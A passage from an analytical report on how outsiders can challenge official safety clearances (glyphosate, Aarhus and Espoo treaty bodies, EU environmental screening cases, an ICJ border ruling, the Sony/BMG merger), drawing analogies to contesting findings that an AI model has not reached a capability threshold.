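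The judges left the part of the decision on wildlife and plants in place because annulling it would have removed new label instructions meant to reduce spray drift. They ordered EPA to replace that part by October 2022. They also found that EPA had broken the Endangered Species Act by not assessing glyphosate's effects on protected species before making its decision. EPA's later assessment found that glyphosate may affect 1,795 of these species. The judges ordered no further remedy for this breach because EPA already had to finish its full review by October.

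In September 2022, EPA withdrew the rest of the interim decision, saying that it could not finish the new ecological analysis by the October deadline. This presumably also withdrew the label requirements that the judges had kept. EPA said that its view on cancer had not changed, but that it would revisit its evaluation and explain it better. Congress later extended the deadline for the full review to October 2026, and EPA gave 2026 as its target for a final decision.

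EPA had apparently not issued a new finding by July 2026. An Inside Retail account of recent pesticide decisions, published that month, does not mention one, although it covers the Supreme Court's June ruling on the separate question of whether Roundup users can sue under state law over the lack of a cancer warning. EPA therefore seems to have gone at least four years without replacing the finding that the Ninth Circuit annulled in 2022, while glyphosate stayed on sale.

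A US court can also annul the permission to sell a weedkiller, rather than only a finding about its safety. In 2024, a federal judge ruled for the challengers and annulled the registrations of three products containing the weedkiller dicamba, because EPA had violated the rules on public input. As a result, farmers could not spray dicamba on their crops in 2025, according to Inside Retail. EPA approved it again in February 2026, for two growing seasons and with tighter limits on its use.

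### How much the standard of review mattered

The standard of review probably explains less of the difference between the two glyphosate rulings than it first appears to. If the New Zealand judge had applied the substantial evidence test, she would have asked whether a reasonable person who had read the European assessments could consider ELI's information insignificant. The answer would probably still have been yes, unless ELI could show that the Authority's reasoning was inconsistent. The lack of any New Zealand assessment might have caused the Authority more trouble, because it would have needed evidence that the European conclusions applied to local products and conditions.

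EPA would probably also have lost under a more lenient standard. Friedland quoted an earlier ruling that unexplained inconsistency is "the hallmark of arbitrary action", and US courts can overturn an agency's action as arbitrary even when they do not apply the substantial evidence test.

The records before the courts differed more. EPA had adopted detailed criteria, published a long paper applying them and received written criticism from its own scientists, so the petitioners could show that EPA had broken its own rules. ELI had no comparable rules to use against the Authority, which had wide freedom to decide what counted as "significant".

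The two regulators also had different questions to answer. EPA's guidelines required robust data before it could call glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, so inconclusive evidence counted against that finding. The Authority only had to decide whether new information justified a reassessment, and the existing approval stayed in place if the evidence was inconclusive. Discretion mattered mainly because it let the Authority avoid a full assessment, rather than because the judge reviewed one too leniently.

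EPA could have made its decision easier to defend by choosing the description "inadequate information". That would have matched what it wrote about lymphoma, and it would not have required a ban on glyphosate, because EPA weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits. But EPA would have had to tell the public that it did not know whether the country's most heavily used weedkiller causes cancer.

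## Public complaints to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee

The EU widened internal review in 2021, in time for the glyphosate challenges, after ClientEarth complained to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. The Committee's nine independent experts examine whether countries are keeping the treaty. They can't overturn an official finding that a product or project is safe. But if a country's law gives outsiders no way to challenge such a finding, outsiders can complain to the Committee that the law breaks the treaty. A complaint from a member of the public is officially called a communication.

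### The Convention's three rights

The Aarhus Convention dates from 1998 and has 48 parties, most of them countries in Europe and Central Asia. The EU is a party in its own right, alongside all its member states. The Convention gives the public three rights:

- to obtain environmental information from public authorities
- to participate in environmental decisions, such as whether to extend the life of a nuclear power station
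- to have access to justice, meaning a court or other body that can review environmental decisions

Challenges to a finding that a capability trigger was not met depend mainly on access to justice. Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention requires each party to let members of the public challenge acts and omissions by companies or public authorities that break its environmental law. Under Article 9(4), the procedures must offer effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate, and must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

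Countries can limit the Article 9(3) right to people who meet criteria in national law, and strict enough criteria could make the right worthless. The Committee has tried to prevent this while accepting that countries need not let everyone challenge everything. Countries may not set criteria that "effectively bar all or almost all environmental organizations", according to a passage quoted in *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, an article on the EU's response to the Convention.

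The Committee interprets environmental law broadly enough to include rules on chemicals and waste. A complaint about the EU AI Act's appeal rules would still have to show that the Act relates to the environment, which is about as doubtful here as it is for internal review.

### From complaint to endorsement

The parties elect the Committee's members, who serve unpaid and do not represent their governments. A case can begin with a complaint from the public, a referral by the Convention's secretariat, or a submission by a party about itself or another party. *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, a presentation Clément gave as the Committee's vice-chair, reports 210 complaints from the public by 17 October 2024 but only three submissions by parties. Romania complained about Ukraine, but states seldom complain about each other, presumably because doing so is diplomatically awkward and invites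 complaints in return.

A communication goes through five stages:

1. The Committee decides whether the complaint is admissible. It considers whether the complainant could have used an appeal at home, unless that appeal would have been inadequate or unreasonably slow.
2. The government concerned replies, and the Committee holds a hearing.
3. The Committee drafts its findings, considers comments on the draft and adopts a final version. If it finds a breach, it usually recommends changes. Neither side can appeal.
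4. The country can accept the findings immediately. Otherwise they go for endorsement to the Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years.
5. The country reports on its progress, and the Committee tells the next meeting whether it has done enough.

The Committee has ruled 35% of complaints inadmissible or closed them without findings, according to *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*, a blog post by barristers at Landmark Chambers.

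The parties normally decide on endorsement by consensus, but if they can't agree, a three-quarters majority of those present and voting is enough. They can declare that a country is breaking the Convention, issue a formal caution, or suspend the country's rights and privileges under the treaty.

Neither the Committee nor the parties can annul a permit or make a country stop a project while a complaint is pending. In urgent cases, the Committee can make recommendations before the parties' next meeting, but it must consult the country concerned and, for some measures, get its agreement.

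### Procedures rather than safety

The Committee decides whether a country offers proper procedures, not whether a pesticide or power station is safe. In March 2025, for example, it found that Spain had broken the Convention over a ministerial order of July 2020, which extended the operation of two reactors at the Almaraz nuclear power station until 2027 and 2028. According to the draft decision, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States*, Spain had not first given the public in Spain and Portugal a proper opportunity to participate. The draft decision does not discuss whether the reactors were safe to run. Spain could have held a proper consultation and then granted the same extension.

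A group that disputes the science behind a clearance can't get an answer from the Committee. The Committee is more useful when a country's rules prevent anyone from examining the science properly. Bulgarian authorities can let a permit take effect while an appeal against it is pending, and people can challenge that early start in court. The draft decision on Bulgaria calls for judges hearing these challenges to make "their own assessment of the risk of environmental damage" instead of relying on the environmental assessment under challenge. This stricter review matters most at this stage, because a court may be unable to undo the damage by the time it decides the main appeal.

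The parties have also asked the UK to change how it decides which members of the public a nuclear project concerns, so that its authorities consider how far the effects of an accident could reach, even if an accident is very unlikely. People far away, including those in other countries, could therefore have a right to participate. By contrast, the EU courts' test of individual concern makes a challenge harder when the danger is widespread.

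### ClientEarth's complaint about the EU courts

ClientEarth contested the EU's individual concern test in 2008, in communication ACCC/C/2008/32. It argued that the EU was breaking Article 9(3) because environmental groups could almost never meet the test and so could not challenge EU institutions' decisions in court.

Internal review did little to fill the gap. At the time, it covered only measures "of individual scope", such as a decision about a named company, and only those adopted under environmental law. From 2007 to 2020, the European Commission rejected about 80% of requests as wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them because the measure was not of individual scope.

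In its first findings, in 2011, the Committee warned that the EU would breach the Convention if its courts kept to their strict approach and internal review did not compensate for it, but it did not declare a breach. The General Court later ruled in favour of groups that wanted a wider internal review, but the Court of Justice reversed those rulings.

On 17 March 2017, the Committee concluded that the EU was in breach of Articles 9(3) and 9(4) because neither the courts' case law nor internal review gave the public adequate access to justice. The Committee recommended that the courts relax their approach or that the EU change its legislation.

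The Commission objected that it could not tell the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU treaties. This was true, but the findings concerned the EU as a whole, and lawmakers could comply even if the Court kept its interpretation. The Commission also argued that the Committee had undervalued another route, in which a group sues in a national court and that court asks the Court of Justice whether an EU measure is valid. But the group depends on the national judges to refer the question.

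The EU's member states, meeting in the Council, wanted the other parties to "take note of" the findings rather than endorse them, and to delete the references to the Court of Justice. The parties could not agree when they met in Montenegro in September 2017. The other parties could not outvote the EU, because it casts 27 of the 48 votes and they needed a three-quarters majority of all the parties, which is 36. The parties postponed the decision until 2021, and the University of Eastern Finland's *Environmental democracy under pressure* describes the episode as a "troubling precedent".

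The Council then asked the Commission to study how the EU could comply. The Commission published a study in October 2019 and proposed an amendment a year later, which the EU adopted in 2021. The amendment made three main changes to internal review:

- It now covers measures of general scope. The Court of Justice had held that an earlier extension of glyphosate's approval was one of these, so groups could not ask for a review of it.
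- It covers any non-legislative measure that breaches environmental law, even if the measure has another purpose, such as trade or energy.
- Members of the public other than environmental groups can use it, under certain conditions.

The Committee also influenced the details. The Commission had proposed an exception for measures that explicitly require further implementing measures by the EU or its member states. The Committee criticised this exception when the EU asked for its advice, and lawmakers dropped it. The exception might well have ruled out challenges like those over glyphosate, because member states still have to authorise the individual products.

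| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| ClientEarth complains | 2008 | |
| The Committee issues its first findings | 2011 | 2–3 years |
| The Committee finds a breach | March 2017 | About 6 years |
| The parties postpone endorsement | September 2017 | 6 months |
| The Commission proposes an amendment | October 2020 | 3 years |
| The EU adopts the amendment and the parties endorse the findings | October 2021 | 1 year |

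The process took about 13 years. Groups won their first judgments on pesticide extensions under the wider procedure four years later, in November 2025.

The test that ClientEarth originally complained about has not changed. The Court of Justice holds that the Convention cannot override the EU treaties, and that the test falls within the freedom Article 9(3) gives countries to set criteria. The Court has never explicitly relied on the Committee's findings about that article. The General Court has mentioned such findings once, to explain why it did not need to decide whether they were binding. Groups therefore still have to go through internal review, and the 2021 amendment did little to increase what they can gain from it.

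### Caseload and delay

The Committee had received 169 communications by June 2019. Clément counted 210 in October 2024, which implies about eight new ones a year. In *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, Bechtel wrote in March 2025 that the Committee had adopted more than 90 sets of findings on public complaints. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020), a study of the Committee's rulings on access to justice, mentions 13 cases in which the Committee found that the country had complied.

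When Bechtel wrote, the Committee was resolving cases from 2015 to 2017, so complainants had waited roughly eight to ten years. The Almaraz complaint from 2020 took about five years, but most of the first reactor's extension had passed by the time the parties met to consider the findings. A group opposed to wind farms waited seven years, until November 2020, for findings on its complaint about EU energy projects. In 2025, the Committee concluded that the EU had still not fully complied.

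These delays probably result more from limited resources than from a recent surge in complaints, since the Committee had received an average of about eleven a year up to June 2019. Its unpaid members have only two full-time staff, and every finding of a breach can lead to years of progress reports. The Committee's chair has since proposed doing less of this follow-up work, which would free time for new complaints but also make it easier for countries to ignore old findings.

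### The November 2025 Meeting of the Parties

The parties met in Geneva from 17 to 20 November 2025, and both the EU and the UK tried to delay endorsement of findings. According to the Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025), the EU proposed deferring findings that the Committee had adopted shortly before the meeting to an extraordinary meeting in 2026. It argued that these findings were too numerous and complex for a proper assessment of what they meant for the Convention.

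An earlier draft of the EU's position proposed a cut-off of nine or twelve months before the meeting. This would have benefited eight countries by delaying all or part of the decisions on them. The eight were Moldova, the UK and six EU members (Bulgaria, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden).

Day reports in *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* that the UK initially wanted to go further and postpone all the Committee's findings about every country for four years. The academics Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that the EU supported this, but the Council's account mentions only the EU's narrower proposal.

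The EU had a fair point about timing, because the Committee had adopted one of its findings against the UK only in October 2025, a month before the meeting. But the Committee had met every deadline, and the parties had used the same timetable for their previous six meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a Committee member who used to advise the Court of Justice, told the parties that "you change the rules for the future, you do not retrofit them". The Committee's chair, Áine Ryall, warned that they were undermining their own compliance system.

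The EU then gave way, but the UK did not. The parties agreed by consensus to postpone only the decision on the UK, which covered two main disputes:

- The Committee had found that the UK failed to consult the public properly on the bill for leaving the EU, and had no consistent system for consulting people on draft laws that could significantly affect the environment.
- It had also found that the UK still had not fixed a long-standing problem with the cost of going to court.

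The UK claimed that endorsing the findings would cause "constitutional upheaval". This is at least arguable for the findings on draft laws, which could affect how ministers prepare bills for Parliament. But it is a weak reason for refusing to endorse the findings on costs, which the parties had already endorsed in earlier decisions.

In April 2026, the Committee asked the UK for a plan of action. Landmark Chambers reports that the UK refused on the grounds that the parties had not endorsed the draft decision. The UK had withheld its own agreement in November, which later gave it a reason not to act. The Environmental Law Foundation's *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice* warns that this could delay action on costs until after the next meeting, in 2029.

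The meeting also involved a dispute over the Committee's independence. The Commission nominated an official from its own legal service as a member, although the Committee has traditionally excluded people who work for a government. The official had a duty of loyalty to the EU and would have helped judge complaints against it and its member states. Norway and Switzerland objected, and Ryall threatened to resign if the parties elected the official, according to Langrand's *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* (2025). The Commission accepted a compromise candidate.

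The parties also agreed to review how the compliance system works. In June 2026, the EU supported a British suggestion that the parties might revisit the 2002 decision that created the Committee. The EU says it wants the system to remain independent and effective. Longer notice of findings would be a reasonable change, but the two parties that tried to delay endorsement in November are now among those pressing to reopen the rules. Funding is a more immediate problem because the Convention's secretariat told the meeting that only about $20,000 was available for 2026.

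### Whether the findings change the law

Bechtel credits the Committee's findings with several changes in the law, including wider rights to challenge German authorities and EU bodies, better public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and limits on what claimants in the UK may have to pay if they lose. He works for ClientEarth, which has an interest in the Committee's success, but the history of ClientEarth's own complaint supports his view. The Court of Justice had left lawmakers to decide whether to widen internal review, and they acted only after the Committee found a breach.

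The EU responded similarly to a later complaint, from two environmental groups that wanted to challenge the Commission's approvals of state subsidies. The Committee upheld their complaint in March 2021. The EU persuaded the other parties to postpone endorsing the finding that October, and in May 2025 the Commission introduced an internal review for these decisions. The Committee's draft report concluded that this was enough. In both cases, the EU resisted endorsement until it had changed its rules.

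The 2020 study is less encouraging. It examined the Committee's rulings on access to justice between 2004 and 2012. In fewer than 41% of the cases, the country had made some progress towards complying, and in 59% it had made none. These figures would fit 9 and 13 cases out of 22, so a few different outcomes would change them considerably. They also predate the EU's 2021 amendment, which resulted from one of the cases in the study. Even so, a finding against a country doesn't guarantee that it will change its law.

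The study concluded that compliance usually depends on how a recommendation fits a country's circumstances, rather than on whether it is legally binding. ClientEarth's case is consistent with this finding. The EU was able to widen internal review by ordinary legislation, but the test for suing in the EU courts, which comes from the judges' reading of a treaty, stayed the same.

The UK introduced cost protection for environmental cases, but this has not resolved complaints from 2013 about the cost of private nuisance claims, in which people sue over problems such as pollution from a neighbouring site. The parties to the Convention recorded in 2017 and again in 2021 that these costs were not fair and could be prohibitive. In February 2026, the barristers' chambers No5 (2026) still listed the problem among the UK's unresolved breaches.

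Formal pressure doesn't always help either. The parties cautioned Bulgaria in 2017 for not letting the public challenge certain land-use plans and construction permits. Bulgaria maintains that the Convention doesn't require the changes they want. The draft decision for the 2025 meeting kept the caution and threatened a second one from January 2028 over public participation. Belarus opposed a decision about its own conduct in 2021, lost the vote and left the Convention the following year. The EU, however, has enough votes to prevent the other parties from overruling it.

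Endorsement seems to matter to governments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) states that endorsed findings become the official interpretation of the Convention and bind its parties. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg think endorsed findings are not directly binding but affect how courts and governments should interpret the treaty. On either view, endorsing a finding against one country can create expectations for all the others, which helps explain why the EU and the UK have tried so hard to delay endorsement.

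## Decisions that a project needs no environmental assessment

Countries that require environmental assessments must decide which projects need one, a step known as screening. If an authority decides that a project is unlikely to have significant effects, the developer can skip the assessment, and the public loses the consultation that comes with it. Among older decisions that outsiders have challenged, screening decisions are the closest to a finding that an AI model has not reached a capability trigger, because the authority decides only whether a threshold has been met. In Austria, a landowner challenged such a decision about a retail park next door. Romania disputed Ukraine's view that a shipping canal in the Danube delta would do no significant harm across the border.

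### How screening works

The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment, 2011/92, sorts projects into two lists. Annex I projects, such as motorways and large power stations, need an assessment because they carry "an inherent risk of significant effects", according to a fact sheet by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). For Annex II projects, such as shopping centres and car parks, each member state decides whether an assessment is necessary. It can examine projects one by one, set thresholds such as a minimum floor area, or do both. Whichever it chooses, it must consider the projects' characteristics, location and potential effects.

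A project that falls below a national threshold may still need an environmental assessment. The directive has a general rule that projects likely to have significant effects need an assessment before they get permission. Kokott (2014), an adviser to the Court, explained in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 13 November 2014* that this rule limits a country's freedom to choose its thresholds, and that the duty to assess can arise directly from the directive.

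If a project needs an assessment, the developer has to describe the project's effects, and the authority has to consult the public and take the results into account. The authority can still approve a harmful project afterwards, so the most a challenger can win at this stage is an assessment and the delay it causes.

Authorities have only limited information when they decide whether a project needs an environmental assessment, since gathering detailed information is the purpose of the assessment. If they wrongly decide that it doesn't, the mistake is hard to expose, because nobody then collects the evidence that might reveal it.

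In *Mellor* (2009), the Court of Justice held that outsiders must be able to check that an authority has screened a project as the law requires and, if necessary, enforce that duty in court. Since an amendment in 2014, the directive has also required authorities to give their main reasons for deciding that a project needs no assessment.

### The retail park in Klagenfurt

Karoline Gruber owned flats that she rented out opposite the entrance to a planned retail park in Klagenfurt, in the Austrian province of Carinthia. On 21 July 2010, the provincial government declared that the project needed no environmental assessment. According to the developer, the government had examined the case individually and found that, even together with similar projects nearby, the retail park would do no considerable harm.

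Austrian law let only the developer, the authorities involved in the permit, the host municipality, and the *Umweltanwalt* (a public ombudsman for the environment) contest this decision. The ombudsman or the municipality could have argued that the project did need an assessment, so the appeal rights weren't entirely one-sided. But nobody entitled to challenge the decision did so in time, and it became final before Gruber received a copy.

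In March 2011, she objected to the decision during the permit procedure, on grounds that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2015), Austria's highest administrative court, later summarised:

- Some of the measurements were several years old and no longer matched current values.
- The government had not examined the access road that the developer now planned.
- Its noise figures contradicted those of the city's own environment department.
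- It had miscounted the parking spaces by leaving out another plot of land.
- It was wrong to conclude that air pollution and noise would not endanger health.

Most of these are complaints about faulty inputs, much like an objection that evaluators tested an AI model with the wrong tools, and nobody examined them. Carinthia's administrative tribunal held that the 2010 decision bound it, and on 21 February 2012 it approved the retail park of about 11,400 square metres. Gruber took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which asked the Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the decision to bind a neighbour who had never been able to contest it.

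### Why the decision could not bind her

The CJEU's *Karoline Gruber v Unabhängiger Verwaltungssenat für Kärnten* (16 April 2015) relies on Article 11 of the directive, which copies the Aarhus Convention almost word for word. Article 11 gives members of the "public concerned" access to a court if they have a sufficient interest or claim that their rights have been infringed. Member states can define these two conditions but must keep access to justice wide. The judges found that Austria's short list shut out many people, including neighbours who might meet the conditions, and that this "near general exclusion" was incompatible with the directive.

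Austria could correct this by letting neighbours either sue over the screening decision itself or raise the point when they challenged the later permit. If it offered neither, the decision could not bind a neighbour who met the national conditions.

The Austrian government argued that neighbours already had adequate protection, because they could object to a permit on the ground that the project would endanger their health or property, or cause unreasonable noise or smells. The judges replied that this procedure mainly protects private interests and has no specific environmental aims. Kokott accepted that another procedure could replace an assessment if it met all the same requirements. She thought it would be surprising if the permit procedure did, because then Austria would have had no reason to run a separate assessment system.

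The government also argued that nobody can foresee at the screening stage who will be affected. Kokott pointed out that this amounts to admitting that the authority doesn't yet know enough about the project's effects, in which case it should not have decided that they would be insignificant.

Someone at the hearing raised the concern that anyone would be able to sue. Kokott thought this groundless because the right to sue is limited to people whom the project affects or is likely to affect, and people or groups with an interest in the procedure, including environmental groups. That answer works for a retail park, whose noise and traffic reach a limited area, but less well for a widespread danger.

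The Court was stricter with Austria than it is with the EU's own institutions. Neighbours of a retail park need only a sufficient interest to challenge the Austrian decision, rather than the direct and individual concern required to challenge an EU institution. The tests differ because the directive provides for wide access to justice and the treaty behind the second test does not.

### The annulled permit

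The Court of Justice left it to the Austrian judges to decide whether Gruber met the national conditions. The tribunal had said that she didn't count as a neighbour because she lived elsewhere and only let the flats. In earlier cases, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had accepted that an owner who had let a flat for years and never stayed there could not suffer from noise or smells. But Gruber went there regularly to mow the lawn, weed, trim the hedges and clear snow. The judges decided that she counted as a neighbour because the retail park might endanger or unreasonably disturb her during these visits.

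On 22 June 2015, they annulled the permit. If the project needed an assessment, the provincial government was responsible for it, and the authority that had issued the permit had no power to issue it. That authority therefore had to examine whether an assessment was necessary, but it had wrongly treated the 2010 decision as settling the question.

After more than four years, Gruber had won the right to have her objections considered. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not find that the retail park needed an assessment, and neither court examined the noise figures or the parking spaces.

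### What followed in Austrian law

Austria had begun to widen the right to challenge screening decisions before the Court ruled in *Gruber*. In February 2012, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings, arguing that too few people could contest these decisions. Austrian lawmakers extended the right that summer, and again after *Gruber*. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2016) set out the changes in a later case about a bypass road.

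| From | Who else could contest a decision that no assessment was needed |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2012 | Recognised environmental organisations, within four weeks of the decision's publication online |
| 16 April 2015 (*Gruber*) | Neighbours with a sufficient interest, when challenging the later permit |
| 2016 | Neighbours directly, in the Federal Administrative Court |

The 2012 amendment let environmental organisations challenge a decision that a project needed no assessment, but not a decision that it did. This is the reverse of the usual one-way appeal right. The government explained that only a decision against assessment could infringe the organisations' rights. Organisations could also read the authority's file from the day the decision appeared online, whereas pesticide campaigners in the EU have had to sue for such access.

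Lawmakers chose not to make the organisations full parties to the screening procedure, because the authority would have had to notify every eligible group about every project. In the bypass case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof confirmed that EU law doesn't require full party status, as long as there is some way to contest the result. This compromise is sensible because an outsider can find most errors from the file and the reasons. The four-week deadline works less well for evidence that emerges later.

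The new right also came too late for the group in the bypass case. The provincial government of Burgenland had decided in December 2010 that the road needed no assessment, and the group asked for a review in May 2013. The court held that the right covered only decisions made after the amendment took effect. But it accepted that organisations must have an effective remedy against such decisions, either directly or in the later permit procedure.

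*Gruber* protects people who had no chance to object, and the Austrian court has not extended that protection to people who did. In a mining permit dispute summarised on the legal database JUSLINE, the screening decision bound the host municipality because the municipality had been a party to the screening procedure, but it did not bind the neighbours.

The 2016 amendment reduced the effect of a successful challenge. It covered projects that still lacked a final permit on 15 April 2015, the day before the *Gruber* judgment, or that faced a pending appeal in Austria's highest courts. If a court annulled a permit because the authority had wrongly treated a screening decision as binding, the developer could keep building and operating until it obtained a new permit, for up to three years. Some protection was fair, because developers had relied on the law as Austrian courts then understood it.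 But three years is long enough to finish a retail park and fill it with shops, and an assessment made after that has much less influence on whether the project is allowed.

### The Espoo Convention's inquiry procedure

A neighbour across a border may have no right to use the courts of the country where a project is planned. The Espoo Convention, adopted in 1991 and in force since 1997, deals with such projects. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the treaty, explains in *The right to have your voice heard and the Espoo Convention* that the treaty normally applies when a project is of a listed type and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The country planning the project must then notify the country at risk and let it take part in an assessment before deciding whether to go ahead.

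The country planning the project is the first to judge whether it is likely to cause harm, and has an interest in deciding that it won't. So the treaty lets the other country challenge that judgement. The two governments must first exchange information and discuss the question. If they can't agree, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent.

Each country appoints one scientific or technical expert to the inquiry commission, and these two choose a third as president. The president can't be a citizen or resident of either country, work for either of them, or have dealt with the matter before. A government can't block the inquiry by refusing to take part. If it fails to appoint an expert, or if the two experts can't agree on a president, the head of UNECE can eventually make the appointment. Both countries have to give the commission the documents it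 needs and help it hear witnesses and experts.

The commission decides only whether significant cross-border harm is likely, and must base its answer on accepted scientific principles. It decides this afresh instead of asking whether the first government's view was reasonable. But the treaty does not give it the power to stop construction, and does not expressly make its answer binding.

### The Bystroe Canal

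In 2004, Ukraine began dredging a deep-water shipping route from the Danube to the Black Sea through the Bystroe, a branch of the river in the Ukrainian part of the delta. Romania, which owns most of the delta, objected. Ukraine argued that the Espoo Convention did not apply, so Romania asked for an inquiry, the first under the treaty.

Romania's motives were probably mixed. It runs the Sulina Canal, a competing route to the sea, and would have lost traffic to a Ukrainian one. An appeal system open to foreign governments will attract some challengers with commercial or strategic interests. The inquiry procedure doesn't exclude them, but it doesn't let them decide the outcome.

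The commission was created in June 2005, after negotiations between the two governments, according to a timeline by the conservation group WWF. That month, Ukraine's environment minister announced that construction would stop, but only until the end of the spawning season. The treaty gives an inquiry two months to report, with a possible extension of two more, but this one took about thirteen months.

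The commission, which reported on 10 July 2006, examined how dredging would change the river and affect the wildlife that depends on it. According to the Council of Europe, the commission found that dredging would affect how water divides between the Bystroe and the Starostambulski, the branch that forms the border. Changes in water levels along the Bystroe would in turn destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest. Sediment stirred up by the dredging would harm fish downstream, and dumping the dredged material at sea would make the coastal water muddier. RFE/RL (2006) reported that the canal would destroy nesting and feeding sites of unique bird colonies.

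The commission concluded unanimously that significant cross-border harm was likely and that the Convention therefore applied. A US diplomatic cable from that month, published by Scoop, describes the members as Ukrainian, Romanian and independent experts, so the Ukrainian expert had rejected Ukraine's position. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as a victory for Romanian interests.

### What Ukraine did next

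Ukraine soon resumed work, although two people quoted in the cable had expected it to comply. Danube Watch's *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) reported that a dredger returned on 4 November to clear silt from stretches that Ukraine had first dredged in 2004. *Finding a common ground for international cooperation*, from the International Commission for the Protection of the Danube River (ICPDR), through which the countries of the river basin cooperate, describes the next stage, in which Ukraine was proceeding with the project and believed that it had met its international obligations.

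Romania then complained to the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee, which reviews whether countries comply with the treaty. The committee's findings went to a meeting of the parties in Bucharest in May 2008 (UNECE, *Report of the Meeting of the Parties to the Convention*, 2008). Ukraine tried to keep a late addition to the findings off the agenda, saying it had seen the document only just before the session. The secretariat replied that it had sent an English version on 7 May and a Russian one on 13 May, and the parties agreed to consider the addition.

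Ukraine also offered to reconsider its final decision on the canal, hold more consultations with the affected countries, and accept an independent expert to examine its environmental laws. Its delegation went further and declared that Ukraine would repeal the decision to carry out the project's second phase. Mediafax's *Espoo Convention* (2008) reports that the parties nevertheless found that Ukraine had broken the Convention and warned it not to continue the works.

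| | On the river | In the treaty bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Ukraine dredges the first phase | Romania asks for an Espoo inquiry and complains to the Aarhus Committee |
| 2005 | Ukraine announces a halt for the spawning season | The Aarhus parties endorse findings against Ukraine, and the inquiry begins |
| July 2006 | | The inquiry finds that significant cross-border harm is likely |
| November 2006 | Dredging resumes | |
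| May 2008 | Ukraine promises to repeal its decision on the second phase | The Espoo parties find a breach and issue a warning |

The commission answered Romania's question only after Ukraine had dredged the first phase. Almost two years later, after the other parties had begun to apply pressure, Ukraine promised to repeal its decision on the second phase. The commission's report alone seems unlikely to have led to that promise.

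The commission's findings did have a lasting effect on how Ukraine assessed the project. *Report on the Public Discussion of the planned activity* (2023) concerns a plan by Ukraine's state ports authority to reconstruct the shipping route. This time there was an environmental assessment, and the assessors used the 2006 findings to decide which cross-border effects mattered most. The Convention would have required roughly the same process before dredging first began.

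### Romania's complaint under the Aarhus Convention

Romania had also complained about the canal to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee in 2004. The Committee considered this complaint together with one from a Ukrainian environmental group, Ecopravo-Lviv. According to a report on the delta produced under the Ramsar Convention, a treaty on wetlands, the Committee concluded that Ukraine had not let the public participate properly or given it the information it was entitled to, and that Ukraine lacked clear rules for applying the Aarhus Convention. The parties to the Aarhus Convention endorsed these conclusions in May 2005.

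This win took less time than the inquiry but was narrower, because the Committee judged only Ukraine's procedures. Romania needed the inquiry to establish that the likely harm was significant and that Ukraine therefore owed Romania an assessment.

### Costa Rica's road along the San Juan River

Screening duties also exist outside these treaties. On 16 December 2015, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, ruled on complaints by Costa Rica and Nicaragua against each other in *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015). One complaint concerned a road that Costa Rica had built near the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. The road was about 160 km long, and about 108 km of it followed the river.

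The judges held that before a state starts an activity that could harm another state's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant cross-border harm. If there is, it must carry out a full assessment. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary check and found little risk, but it produced no evidence of the check. The judges decided for themselves that the risk had been high enough to require a full assessment, given the road's length, its closeness to the river and the protected wetlands downstream. Costa Rica's later studies did not make up for the missing assessment, because a state must do the assessment before it builds.

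Nicaragua won only a declaration that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully. It failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm, since sediment from the road made up at most 2% of what the river carried. The ICJ therefore found that Costa Rica had not breached its duty to avoid such harm, and refused to order it to restore the area.

In the same judgment, Nicaragua successfully defended its own decision not to carry out a full assessment. Costa Rica had complained about Nicaragua's dredging of the San Juan, but Nicaragua had studied the plan in 2006 and found that it would not significantly affect the flow of a Costa Rican river. Experts for both sides later agreed. Because there was no risk of significant harm, a full assessment was not required.

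Costa Rica lost on whether it should have done an environmental assessment, even though nobody proved that its road had caused significant damage, because the judges considered the risk at the time Costa Rica made its decision. A similar rule for AI would let a challenger contest a clearance before any accident, and a developer could not avoid the rule by never testing the model. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to show that it had checked whether Internal Model 1 was near the Critical trigger, even if it had never given the model a rating.

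## The Sony/BMG merger clearance and the equal standard of proof

In July 2004, the European Commission allowed Sony and Bertelsmann to merge their recorded-music businesses without conditions. Impala, an association of independent record labels, challenged the clearance and won in 2006. Two years later the Court of Justice overturned that ruling, but it agreed with Impala that the Commission must meet the same standard of proof to clear a merger as to prohibit one. EU merger law therefore doesn't presume that a merger is harmless. The merged company, Sony BMG, kept trading during the litigation.

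### How the Commission changed its mind

Companies planning a large merger in the EU must notify the Commission and wait for its decision. Under the regulation that applied to this merger, the Commission had to prohibit any merger that would create or strengthen a dominant position and so significantly impede competition, and clear the rest. Bertelsmann and Sony notified the Commission of their merger on 9 January 2004. They owned two of the five big record companies, the "majors". The five together held 72% to 93% of the market, depending on the country. The merger left four companies with 80% of the world market, according to IMPALA's *European Court Annuls Sony/BMG Merger Independents Win Landmark Judgement* (2006).

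The main worry was that the majors could keep prices high without an illegal agreement, because each would expect the others to do the same. Companies that can sustain this have a "collective dominant position". In an earlier case, *Airtours*, the EU courts set three conditions for it. The companies must be able to see whether one of them is undercutting the rest, they must have a way to punish undercutting, and smaller rivals and customers must be unable to disrupt the arrangement.

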